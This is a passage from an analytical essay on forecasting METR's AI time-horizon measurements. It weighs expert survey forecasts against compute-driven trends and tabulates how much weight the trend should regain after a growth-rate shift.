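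Weights had very little effect for a forecaster who used the slow trend. The experts and the slow trend were only 0.12 doublings apart, so cutting the trend's weight from 80 percent to 20 percent changes the forecast by 0.07 doublings. Replacing the slow rate with the 131-day rate changes it by 0.65. Because the experts and the slow trend agreed so closely, a rule like FiftyPlusOne's, which widens the range when sources disagree, would have widened it by almost nothing.

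The mixture's range does better than its center. If each trend's error is 0.8 doublings, the mixture's standard deviation is 0.86, and an 80 percent interval runs from 2.3 to 10.4 hours, which covers both possible answers. It doesn't cover the 26.7 hours that Naam reports for September 1, apparently also at 80 percent success. But that number is reconstructed from benchmark scores, and Naam cites it as an example of how badly extrapolations can mislead. He contrasts it with a horizon of about 12 minutes for real research work, based on OpenAI's internal data.

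Restarting the trend on May 8 would have improved the forecast more than any reweighting could. With 237 days left, growth from 3.1 hours would reach 7.2 hours at the slow rate, 10.9 at the 131-day doubling time, and about 14 at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November. But one high reading was weak evidence about the growth rate, because the slow and fast trends had separated by less than 0.05 doublings in the 18 days since the survey opened. With measurement noise of half a doubling, the Mythos result should raise q from 0.60 to only about 0.64. The forecaster should therefore have moved the starting level a lot and the growth rate very little.

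The survey's longer-range question is a harder test of the experts. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, AI would reach 8 hours in August 2027 at METR's slow rate and in March 2027 at the 131-day rate. Going from the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in mid-2030 implies a doubling time of almost three years, compared with the seven months implied by their 2026 forecast. The medians of two questions don't have to be consistent, but many panelists seem to have expected growth to slow sharply. If the 7.3-hour estimate is about right, AI has already nearly reached 8 hours.

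### When weight should return to the trend

A forecaster who moves weight to experts after a shift should plan to move it back to the compute trend. Each new reading makes the estimate of the new growth rate more precise, while the experts' error may not shrink.

The table shows how the trend's weight changes as readings arrive about every two and a half months, each with noise of half a doubling. It assumes the forecaster discards everything from before the shift. The experts' error stays at 1.5 doublings for one-year forecasts and 1.9 for five-year forecasts. The trend's error combines uncertainty in the rate, an error of 0.5 doublings in the starting level, and yearly shocks of 0.5 doublings.

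| Readings since the shift | Months | Error of the rate, doublings a year | Trend weight, 1 year ahead | Trend weight, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record, before the shift | – | 0.3 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 38% | 4% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.6 | 72% | 26% |
| 9 | 19 | 0.3 | 79% | 47% |

For a one-year forecast, most of the weight should return to the trend within a year of the shift. This takes longer for a five-year forecast, because an error in the trend's rate repeats in every year of the forecast. Twelve months after the shift, the experts should still have about three-quarters of the weight in the five-year forecast.

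The drop in the trend's weight at five months is exaggerated, because the forecaster can still use some of the old record. If the forecaster starts from the old rate and assumes that a shift typically changes it by about 0.9 doublings a year, combining that with the three new readings cuts the error in the estimated rate from 1.8 to 0.8 doublings a year. The trend then keeps 66 percent of the weight in the one-year forecast instead of 38 percent. It should keep even more if the shift has also made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

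Changes in how METR measures horizons complicate the count of new readings. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, or about half a doubling, but barely changes the doubling time. After a correction like that, a forecaster can keep the estimated rate and reset the level. A new set of tasks can also change the rate. The January suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so a forecaster shouldn't fit one line to readings from before and after a change of tasks unless METR has tested some of the same models on both sets.

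By late 2026, the faster growth that started with reasoning models had lasted well over 19 months. If that was the only acceleration, a forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2027 should again rely mostly on the trend, fitted to recent data. But if a second acceleration began in late 2025, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests, forecasters have only about a year of data on the current rate, and the third row of the table is a better guide.

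The weight can return to the trend at different times for different questions. Epoch AI cautions that the speedup it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately pushed for progress and a computer can easily check the answers. Legal research and laboratory work may have few or no comparable measurements since 2024. On those questions, a panel that includes lawyers and biologists should keep a larger share of the weight until someone has measured a trend.
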